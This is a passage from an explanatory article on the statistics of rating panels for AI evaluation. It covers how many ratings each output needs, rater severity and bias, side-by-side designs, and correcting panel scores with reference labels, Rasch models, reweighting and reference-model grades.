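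The calibration sets also showed differences that z-scores can't remove. On a scale from 0 to 100, one English-to-Japanese rater never went below 52, and others clustered their scores around the marks on the slider. Z-scores shift and rescale a rater's scores but keep the shape of their distribution. They also can't make raters agree on an order. Rank correlations between pairs of English-to-Japanese raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of only 0.25.

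### How many ratings each output needs

Riley and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, collecting one rating per translation consistently gave more stable rankings than collecting two ratings per translation for half as many documents.

A short calculation explains why. Let N be the number of prompts and K the number of ratings per answer. The gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt, with variance V<sub>prompts</sub>, and individual ratings add noise, with variance V<sub>ratings</sub>. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average gap is:

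$$\frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{ratings}}}{NK}$$

The budget fixes the product NK, so increasing K reduces N. This makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged. The company in the example should therefore collect one rating per answer on 500 prompts rather than five per answer on 100 prompts, unless new prompts are expensive to write.

Two other studies seem to contradict this. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that the smallest budget that could separate two models almost always used more than ten ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that as many as 100 can be worthwhile.

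But these studies mainly used human ratings as an answer key for models that predict people's responses, such as a model that labels comments as toxic. If 30% of people find a comment toxic, a single rating is a poor way to check whether a model predicted that share correctly. Riley and colleagues instead averaged ratings of the systems' own outputs, which doesn't require a precise score for each output. In Homan and colleagues' simulations, the best number of ratings also depended on the measure. Adding items helped most when the measure compared which model came closer to the human ratings on each item, while adding ratings per item helped most when it was each model's distance from the human average.

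One rating per answer is therefore usually enough to estimate a model's average rating or unsafe rate. A majority vote needs several ratings per answer, preferably an odd number. In Jha's study, the two experts on each item disagreed about half the time, so the rule for breaking ties decided many of the labels. Four of the five rules that Jha tried gave the same ranking from crowd and expert labels, but under the fifth, four of the six models ranked differently.

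Even when one rating per answer is enough to rank the models, several people should rate some of the same answers. Otherwise nobody can tell whether two raters rank the models differently because of their preferences or because of their prompts. A calibration set can also serve this purpose if it includes answers from every model.

### Why a few raters can give false confidence

Standard significance tests treat a thousand ratings the same way whether they come from five people or 500. Suppose five raters each judge 400 answers from model A and 400 from model B, and call about 10% of the answers unsafe. If all 2,000 ratings of each model were independent, the standard error of the gap between the models would be about 0.9 points. A gap of 3 points would then be more than three standard errors and would look reliable.

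Now suppose that raters differ in which model they favour, so that the gap one rater would find with unlimited answers typically differs from the average rater's by 4 points. With five raters, this adds an error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points. The total standard error is then √(0.9² + 1.8²), or about 2 points, and the 3-point gap could easily be due to the choice of raters. More answers from the same five people would reduce the 0.9-point error but not the 1.8-point error. Splitting the same total number of ratings among twelve raters would reduce the total standard error to about 1.5 points.

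Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect on the DICES safety ratings, where the same people rated every conversation. They compared two simulated models. One gave the labels that another sample of the raters would give, and the other did the same but with 30% of its labels changed at random. They then used two kinds of resampling to test whether the data were enough to distinguish the models. The first drew new raters for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, while the second drew raters and kept all of each person's ratings together.

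With 5,000 ratings, drawing raters afresh gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy, and drawing whole raters gave 0.045. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, the second only just. The method mattered more when the models were closer. With 20% of labels changed, drawing raters afresh gave a significant difference in accuracy at 25,000 ratings, while drawing whole raters didn't give one even at 50,000.

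Batches cause a similar problem. In a dataset of social media comments, all 20 comments in a batch had the same raters. When Pandita and colleagues kept the batches together in the resampling, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They tried only a few budgets, and the next lower ones were 250 and 1,000 respectively, so the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold.

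Pandita and colleagues criticise the usual practice of collecting three to five ratings per item without recording who gave them. Three ratings per answer from a rotating pool of 100 people are much safer than three from the same three people throughout, but a reader can't tell which method was used without rater identities. If two models are equally good and each rater is equally likely to favour either one, three raters will all favour the same model a quarter of the time. Three people also give little information about how much raters in general differ, so a 95% interval based on each rater's score gap between the models has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with about 2 for a large panel.

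### Hidden names and side-by-side comparison

Evaluators should hide the models' names, remove any text in which a model identifies itself, and shuffle the order of the answers. These steps take little work, but they don't stop raters from favouring a model's style.

Evaluators must also decide whether raters score answers one at a time or see two models' answers to the same prompt side by side and pick the better one. As in HUMAINE, side-by-side choices remove the effect of rater severity but don't measure how good each model is on an absolute scale. They also leave rater-by-model interaction in place, because a rater who dislikes long answers will keep choosing the shorter one.

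Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or just said which of two was better. The study used five pairs of similar systems for each language pair. The table gives agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) and the share of ties.

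| | Singly, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

All three methods ranked the systems in each Chinese-to-English pair the same way. They differed on one of the five English-to-German pairs, where one system scored significantly better under both error-marking methods but preferences alone slightly favoured the other. Song and colleagues estimate that collecting only preferences costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it can miss small differences.

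Raters were more consistent when they saw two translations together. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked it consistently in 27% of cases if they rated the translations separately and in 67% if they rated them side by side. Some of the improvement could have another cause, because the separate ratings came from 2023 and the side-by-side ratings from 2024.

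Side-by-side rating with error marking also keeps the score levels, because each translation gets its own score. GPT-4's German translations scored −0.29 next to one competitor and −0.31 next to another, so the competitor seems to have made little difference, though this is only one case. Raters on a safety panel could likewise see two answers together and label each one safe or unsafe.

Side-by-side designs also need a balanced choice of opponents. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so raters may not cover them all. Knowles recalls that in WMT's earlier rankings, systems could lose more often because they faced human translations more often. The order of the two answers can matter too, at least for AI judges. Jha's three AI judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

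### Testing whether a ranking depends on its panel

An evaluator can check how much a ranking depends on the panel if the data show who gave each rating. Jha had to leave out the well-known HelpSteer2 dataset because it provides only combined scores, without rater identities.

The simplest check is to drop one rater at a time and recalculate every score. The evaluator should remove that rater's ratings of all the models, since removing them for only some would leave the models with different panels. If two models change order when one rater is dropped, their order depends on that rater. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing individual votes, as little as 0.003% of the total, could also change the top model on popular ranking sites. This is the worst case, in which exactly the right votes are removed.

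The evaluator should next split the panel by group, such as older and younger raters, and rank the models separately for each. Both groups should have rated the same answers. Smaller panels disagree more by chance, so the evaluator should also split the panel at random many times into groups of the same sizes. If tau between the older and younger raters' rankings is 0.6, and only 2% of random splits give a tau that low, age probably matters. If 30% do, the result is weak evidence of an age difference.

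Resampling shows how much the results could vary with other raters and prompts of the same kind. In a crossed design, it works like this:

1. Draw raters at random from the panel, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before.
2. Draw prompts in the same way.
3. Recalculate all the models' scores using the same draws for every model.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times.

The middle 95% of the resampled results gives an interval for each model's level and for each gap between models. The share of resamples in which model A beats model B shows how stable their order is. If raters worked in batches, the evaluator should draw whole batches first, then prompts and raters within them. Resampling works poorly for very small panels, since three raters drawn with replacement can form only ten different combinations. It also can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares.

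To find a bias that a panel's raters share, the evaluator needs a second panel, recruited differently, to rate every model's answers to a random subset of the prompts. The evaluator then calculates how much each model's score shifted, using only the answers that both panels rated, and splits the shifts into severity and interaction as in the example of panels X, Y and Z.

The subset has to be fairly large. If the two panels disagree on 15% of answers, the standard error of one model's shift is about 3.9 points with 100 answers per model and 1.9 points with 400. With 100 answers, models can shift by different amounts by chance, so the evaluator should allow for this before attributing the differences to the panel.

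The evaluator can then compare the shifts with the gaps between models. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, two models have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the gap between them is less than about 1.65 times the typical change in such gaps. In Jha's data, that threshold was about 4.3 points, but it may differ for safety ratings.

The results should include changes in both ranks and scores, with intervals. A report on the company's four models might state that the second panel's unsafe rates were 5 points higher on average (95% interval 3 to 7), that the second panel reversed the order of one of the six pairs of models, and that the gap between A and B fell from 3 points to 1 (interval −2 to 4). A buyer choosing between A and B would know from this that the ratings don't show which is safer. The buyer couldn't learn that from a tau of 0.67 alone.

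## Can biased scores be corrected?

A panel can rank items sensibly and still make poor decisions at a fixed threshold. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In one method, the model rated each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it picked the better of two papers at a time, and the Elo formula, which is used to rate chess players, converted its choices into scores. A paper counted as good if its human reviewers had given it an average of at least 6.

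Both methods separated good papers from bad ones about equally well. Given one of each, direct rating scored the good paper higher 68% of the time and the comparative method did so 67% of the time, with ties counted as half. But when Huang and Zhou also used 6 as the pass mark for the AI scores, direct rating classified only 42% of the papers correctly, compared with 64% for the comparative method. Rejecting every paper would have been correct 60% of the time. The direct ratings averaged about two points too high, and 97% of them fell between 6 and 8, so direct rating rejected only 4% of the papers that should have failed.

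Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting each method's pass mark to reject 59.5% of the papers, the true share. Cohen's kappa for direct rating rose from 0.004 to 0.112, above the comparative method's 0.079. The comparative method had therefore looked better because of where its scores fell rather than how well it ordered papers. Huang and Zhou had stretched its scores to fill the range from 1 to 10, which pulled them towards the middle. Even with the new pass marks, neither method was more accurate than rejecting every paper.

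Huang and Zhou had to know the true share of bad papers to move the pass mark, and they couldn't get this from the AI scores. Correcting the overall level of a panel's scores always requires information from outside its ratings.

The simplest correction is to measure the panel's average error on a few outputs with trusted scores and subtract it from the panel's scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one harsh AI judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000. Subtracting its average error on 100 human-scored essays cut that to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. This method corrects the average, but not disagreements about particular essays. It also assumes that a judge is equally harsh on good and bad work. On two of four other essay sets, all 11 judges tested were harsher, relative to human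 markers, on stronger essays than on weaker ones.

### Estimating the panel's error rates

For safe/unsafe labels, an evaluator who knows the panel's hit rate and false-alarm rate can run the earlier error-rate formula backwards:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The correction needs reference labels for some of the outputs, which are judgments that the evaluator treats as correct.

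Suppose the strict panel from the earlier example rates 5,000 of a model's answers and calls 23% unsafe. Experts label a random 200 of those answers and find 20 unsafe and 180 safe. The panel had flagged 19 of the 20 unsafe answers and 27 of the 180 safe ones, so its hit rate is 95% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. The corrected unsafe rate is (23 − 15)/(95 − 15), or 10%.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Write p for the reported rate, t for the corrected rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The standard error is approximately:

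$$\frac{1}{h-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + t^2\,\frac{h(1-h)}{n_{\text{unsafe}}} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here N is the number of answers the panel rated, and the two n's are the numbers of reference labels of each kind. The standard error is 0.6 points for the uncorrected 23% and 3.1 points for the corrected 10%, which gives the corrected figure a 95% interval of about 4% to 16%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, because it applies to safe answers, which are the large majority. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then assigning the remaining labels to whichever kind of answer would reduce the uncertainty most.

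For a single model, the correction in this example is worse than using the 200 expert labels alone, which also give an estimate of 10%, with a standard error of only 2.1 points. The correction is more useful when the same error rates apply to many models. With 20 models, an evaluator could then correct every score with the same 200 labels instead of collecting 200 for each model, or 4,000 in all.

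Correcting every model's score with the same error rates is safe only if the panel's error rates are the same for every model. This correction also can't fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number. If the panel has two models in the wrong order, the division widens the false gap between them.

This happened with the biology questions on which an AI judge put Gemma about 13 points behind Qwen, although Gemma was actually 5 points ahead. When Fiedler corrected both scores with shared error rates, Gemma fell 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Estimating the error rates separately for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. It was this wide because the judge was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the correction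 formula divided by a number close to zero.

Similar error rates don't guarantee a good result either. On mathematics questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the judge's overall ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't differ significantly between them. Correcting the scores with shared error rates still widened a false gap from 4.6 points to 8.9. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when the rates differ or the judge is poor.

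The formula can also give a negative number for very safe models, because a panel's reported rate can fall below its false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers' comments were similar. Its classifier had raised 3 false alarms on 94 dissimilar pairs, so the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier reported a rate below 3.2%. In a safety test, a corrected rate of zero would mean that false alarms could account for all the panel's flags, but the model might still sometimes give unsafe answers.

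### Combining panel ratings with reference labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the same materials without estimating error rates. It starts with the panel's average for all the answers and adds the average difference between the reference labels and the panel's ratings on the labelled ones:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{panel, all answers} + (\text{reference, labelled answers} - \text{panel, labelled answers})$$

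In the example, the panel called 23% of all the answers unsafe. Of the 200 labelled answers, the panel called 46 (23%) unsafe and the experts called 20 (10%) unsafe. The corrected estimate is 23 + (10 − 23), or 10%. The method works whether or not the panel's errors follow a pattern, and it also works for points scales. But each model needs its own set of labelled answers, chosen at random from all its answers.

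A refinement called PPI++ gives the panel less weight if its ratings are a poor guide to the reference labels:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{reference, labelled} + \lambda \times (\text{panel, all} - \text{panel, labelled})$$

A weight λ of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the panel. The best weight in the example is about 0.4.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
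| Panel alone, 5,000 answers | 23% | 0.6 points |
| 200 reference labels alone | 10% | 2.1 points |
| Error-rate formula | 10% | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 10% | 2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 10% | 1.8 points |

The first row has the smallest standard error and the worst estimate. The estimate in the last row is about as precise as one from 290 reference labels alone, so the panel's 5,000 ratings save the evaluator only about 90 expert labels. A more accurate panel would save more. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that PPI++ gives more precise estimates than the error-rate formula.

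This method corrects each model's score separately, so it can fix a wrong ranking. It did so in Fiedler's biology test, where PPI++ put Gemma ahead with both judges. But it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 5, and three of its four intervals missed the true value.

*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested the method on a benchmark of human preferences between models' answers. At full weight, the method recovered the models' order poorly, partly because the automatic evaluators' scores were on a different scale from the human preferences. Rescaling the scores first helped greatly. With 400 labels, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.941 with the true one, but it still put the wrong model first about a third of the time.

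A corrected average can also look accurate when the panel contributes nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges' scores with workers' own ratings and found that replacing every judge's score with the workers' average, which contains no information from the judges, brought the overall error close to zero. To show that a panel is useful, an evaluator should therefore compare the precision of the corrected estimate with that of an estimate from the reference labels alone.

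### Estimating each rater's severity

If raters judged different outputs, some models may have had harsher raters than others. Educational testers handle this with the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It estimates the quality of each output and the severity of each rater together:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)} = \text{quality} - \text{question difficulty} - \text{rater severity} - \text{threshold}_k$$

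The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives grade k instead of the grade below it. A better output raises those odds, and a harsher rater or a question on which high grades are hard to get lowers them. The threshold allows some steps on the scale to be harder to reach than others.

To tell a harsh rater from a bad set of outputs, the model needs outputs that link the raters. Suppose one rater judges model A, another judges model C, and both judge a shared set of answers. The first rater passes 50% of the shared answers, which is odds of 1 to 1, and the second passes 80%, or 4 to 1. The second rater's odds are thus four times as high. That rater also passes 80% of model C's answers, and dividing those odds by four gives 1 to 1, so the first rater would probably have passed about 50%. The first rater passed 60% of A's answers. C led by 80% to 60% on the raw ratings, but A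 leads by 60% to 50% after the adjustment. (This shortcut treats the answers in each set as equally good, while the full model estimates each answer's quality.)

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to news summaries from 17 AI systems and two baselines. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. On the raw ratings, T5 was the best of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Harsh raters had judged one of those two systems, and one of these raters mostly used the middle of the scale.

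This is weak evidence that the raw ranking was wrong. Most raters had judged all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which should already have cancelled out much of the effect of their severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe the analysis as a proof of concept, also fitted a separate Rasch model to each system's summaries because they couldn't estimate a joint one. Each fit sets its own zero point, so the adjusted scores of different systems may not be on the same scale.

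Even a joint fit has an arbitrary zero. Adding the same number to every output's quality and every rater's severity doesn't change the model's predictions, so the analyst must fix the zero by convention, such as by setting the raters' average severity to zero. *DRIVE-T* (2025), a study of how to test people's ability to read charts, notes that the model can't be estimated without such a constraint. A Rasch model can therefore show that one rater is harsher than another, but not that the whole panel is too harsh. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the 219-point spread between the judges was the same whether the zero came from human scores or from the judges' own average, and only the claim that the judges were harsher than people depended on the human scores.

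### Human and AI raters of hate speech

An analyst can measure a whole panel's severity by fixing the scale with another panel's ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI models on 70 of the comments.

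All nine AI raters flagged signs of hatefulness more readily than the median person did. (Sachdeva and Boudol call this *lower* severity because, in their model, a severe rater needs more evidence to call a comment hateful.) The AI raters ranked a larger set of 5,990 comments much as people had, with a rank correlation of 0.916 between the two sets of scores. On these results alone, the AI panel's scores seem to need only a uniform shift.

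But the AI raters' severity varied with the group a comment targeted. In 82 of 126 combinations of AI rater and target group, the ratings differed from what the rater's general severity predicted by a statistically significant amount. All nine raters flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. If one chatbot's hateful answers were mainly about Muslims and another's mainly about gay people, these raters would judge the first more harshly than people would, even after an adjustment for general severity.

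Severity also depended on the order of the ten questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring grades fell by almost half. A severity estimate may therefore not carry over to a new questionnaire.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found a larger disagreement that severity couldn't explain. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to the ratings of 17 small AI judges. With severity removed, the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when they used only the three experts and the seven largest AI judges, so agreement depended heavily on which raters were in each panel.

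### Reweighting the raters

If a panel has too many members of one group, an evaluator can give each group the weight it has in the target population. Survey researchers call this post-stratification:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{groups}} \text{share of population} \times \text{average rating in group}$$

Suppose younger people make up 80% of a 100-person panel but 50% of the target population. The table shows invented percentages of answers rated unsafe.

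| | Younger raters | Older raters | Raw panel score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 16 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Model B | 9 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.5 |

Reweighting changes which model looks safer because older raters object much more to model A. If they had been harsher on both models by the same amount, reweighting would have raised both scores without changing their order.

Weighting the two groups equally makes the score less precise. The 20 older raters now supply half of the score, so each one counts four times as much as a younger rater. If ratings vary equally within both groups, the panel of 100 is only as precise as a balanced panel of 64.

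HUMAINE, the public ranking of chatbots described earlier, uses this correction. Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people in each demographic group, so that even small groups had enough raters, and weighted the results to match US and UK census data. Their statistical model adds up separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it can miss a preference that appears only in a combination of these, such as one shared by older Democrats but not by older people or Democrats in general.

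Reweighting depends on the raters in each group being similar to the group's other members. The older people in HUMAINE had all signed up for paid online research, and they may be more comfortable with chatbots than most people their age. Weighting by age can't correct for any such difference. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no raters on the panel. HUMAINE's results provide no direct evidence about people in India, and a safety panel without disabled members can't represent them by giving other people's ratings more weight.

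### Grading against a reference model

An evaluator without trusted labels can have the same panel rate a reference model and report other models' scores relative to it, as *AILuminate* does for most of its grades. Its reference is a composite of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to MLCommons. A system gets "Very Good" if it has at most half as many violations as the reference, and "Fair" if it has at least 1.5 but less than 3 times as many. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still uses these grades, noting that several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" under normal conditions.

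False alarms distort these ratios because, unlike missed unsafe answers, they don't change every score by the same factor. Suppose the reference truly gives unsafe answers 4% of the time and a safer model 1% of the time. The safer model's true ratio is 0.25, which should earn it a "Very Good". A panel that catches 90% of unsafe answers and flags 2% of safe ones reports 5.5% and 2.9%, which raises the ratio to 0.52 and lowers the grade to "Good". False alarms also make a model that is worse than the reference look better than it is, because they bring every ratio closer to 1.

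Two reference models would remove both kinds of bias if the panel has constant error. The evaluator would calculate how far a model's score lies between theirs:

$$\frac{\text{model} - \text{reference 1}}{\text{reference 2} - \text{reference 1}}$$

The subtractions remove the false-alarm rate, and the division removes the shrinking of the gaps. The method is like calibrating a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water. Suppose the references are the two models just described, whose reported rates are 2.88% and 5.52% before rounding. If the panel reports 3.76% for a third model, that model lies a third of the way between them. Its true rate is 2%, but the evaluator can calculate that only if they know the references' true rates.

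Neither version changes the ranking, because every score goes through the same calculation. A relative grade also depends on the choice of reference. MLCommons says that "Good" means a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art. If the small open models improve and MLCommons updates the reference, a system's grade could fall even if its answers stay the same.

### What is a "true" level?

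The first two corrections treat the reference labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree about each answer or have a rule for settling their disagreements. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study tasks where this assumption fails because more than one label is reasonable. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on the reader's culture.

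In such cases, the evaluator has to choose both a population and a rule for turning its opinions into a score. Suppose that 80% of the target population would call 5 of a model's 100 answers unsafe, 30% would call another 15 unsafe, and nobody objects to the rest. If an answer counts as unsafe when at least half of people object, the unsafe rate is 5%. If the cut-off is a quarter, the rate is 20%. Averaged across all the answers, the share of people who object is 8.5%. All three figures are correct, and more ratings wouldn't show which one to use. Guerdan and colleagues call the cut-off a policy decision.

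Making raters choose a single label can also make an AI judge look wrong when it agrees with them. A person who thinks both "safe" and "unsafe" are reasonable usually has to pick one, and a judge with the same view may pick the other. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every label they find reasonable. When they had five AI models judge the toxicity of text, the judge chosen by the usual agreement checks performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for this ambiguity. They warn that prediction-powered inference has the same problem because it relies on the same human labels.

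A developer can instead adopt a written standard and treat careful expert judgments under it as the truth. The target is then clearer, but the standard may differ from public opinion. In the DICES study, experts called a chatbot's conversations unsafe more often than a majority of the crowd did, by 26 percentage points. Correcting the crowd's score to match the experts' would raise the chatbot's unsafe rate by 26 points, and the opposite correction would lower it by as much. Either correction could be statistically sound, and the choice depends on whether the score should represent the experts' standard or the crowd's opinion.
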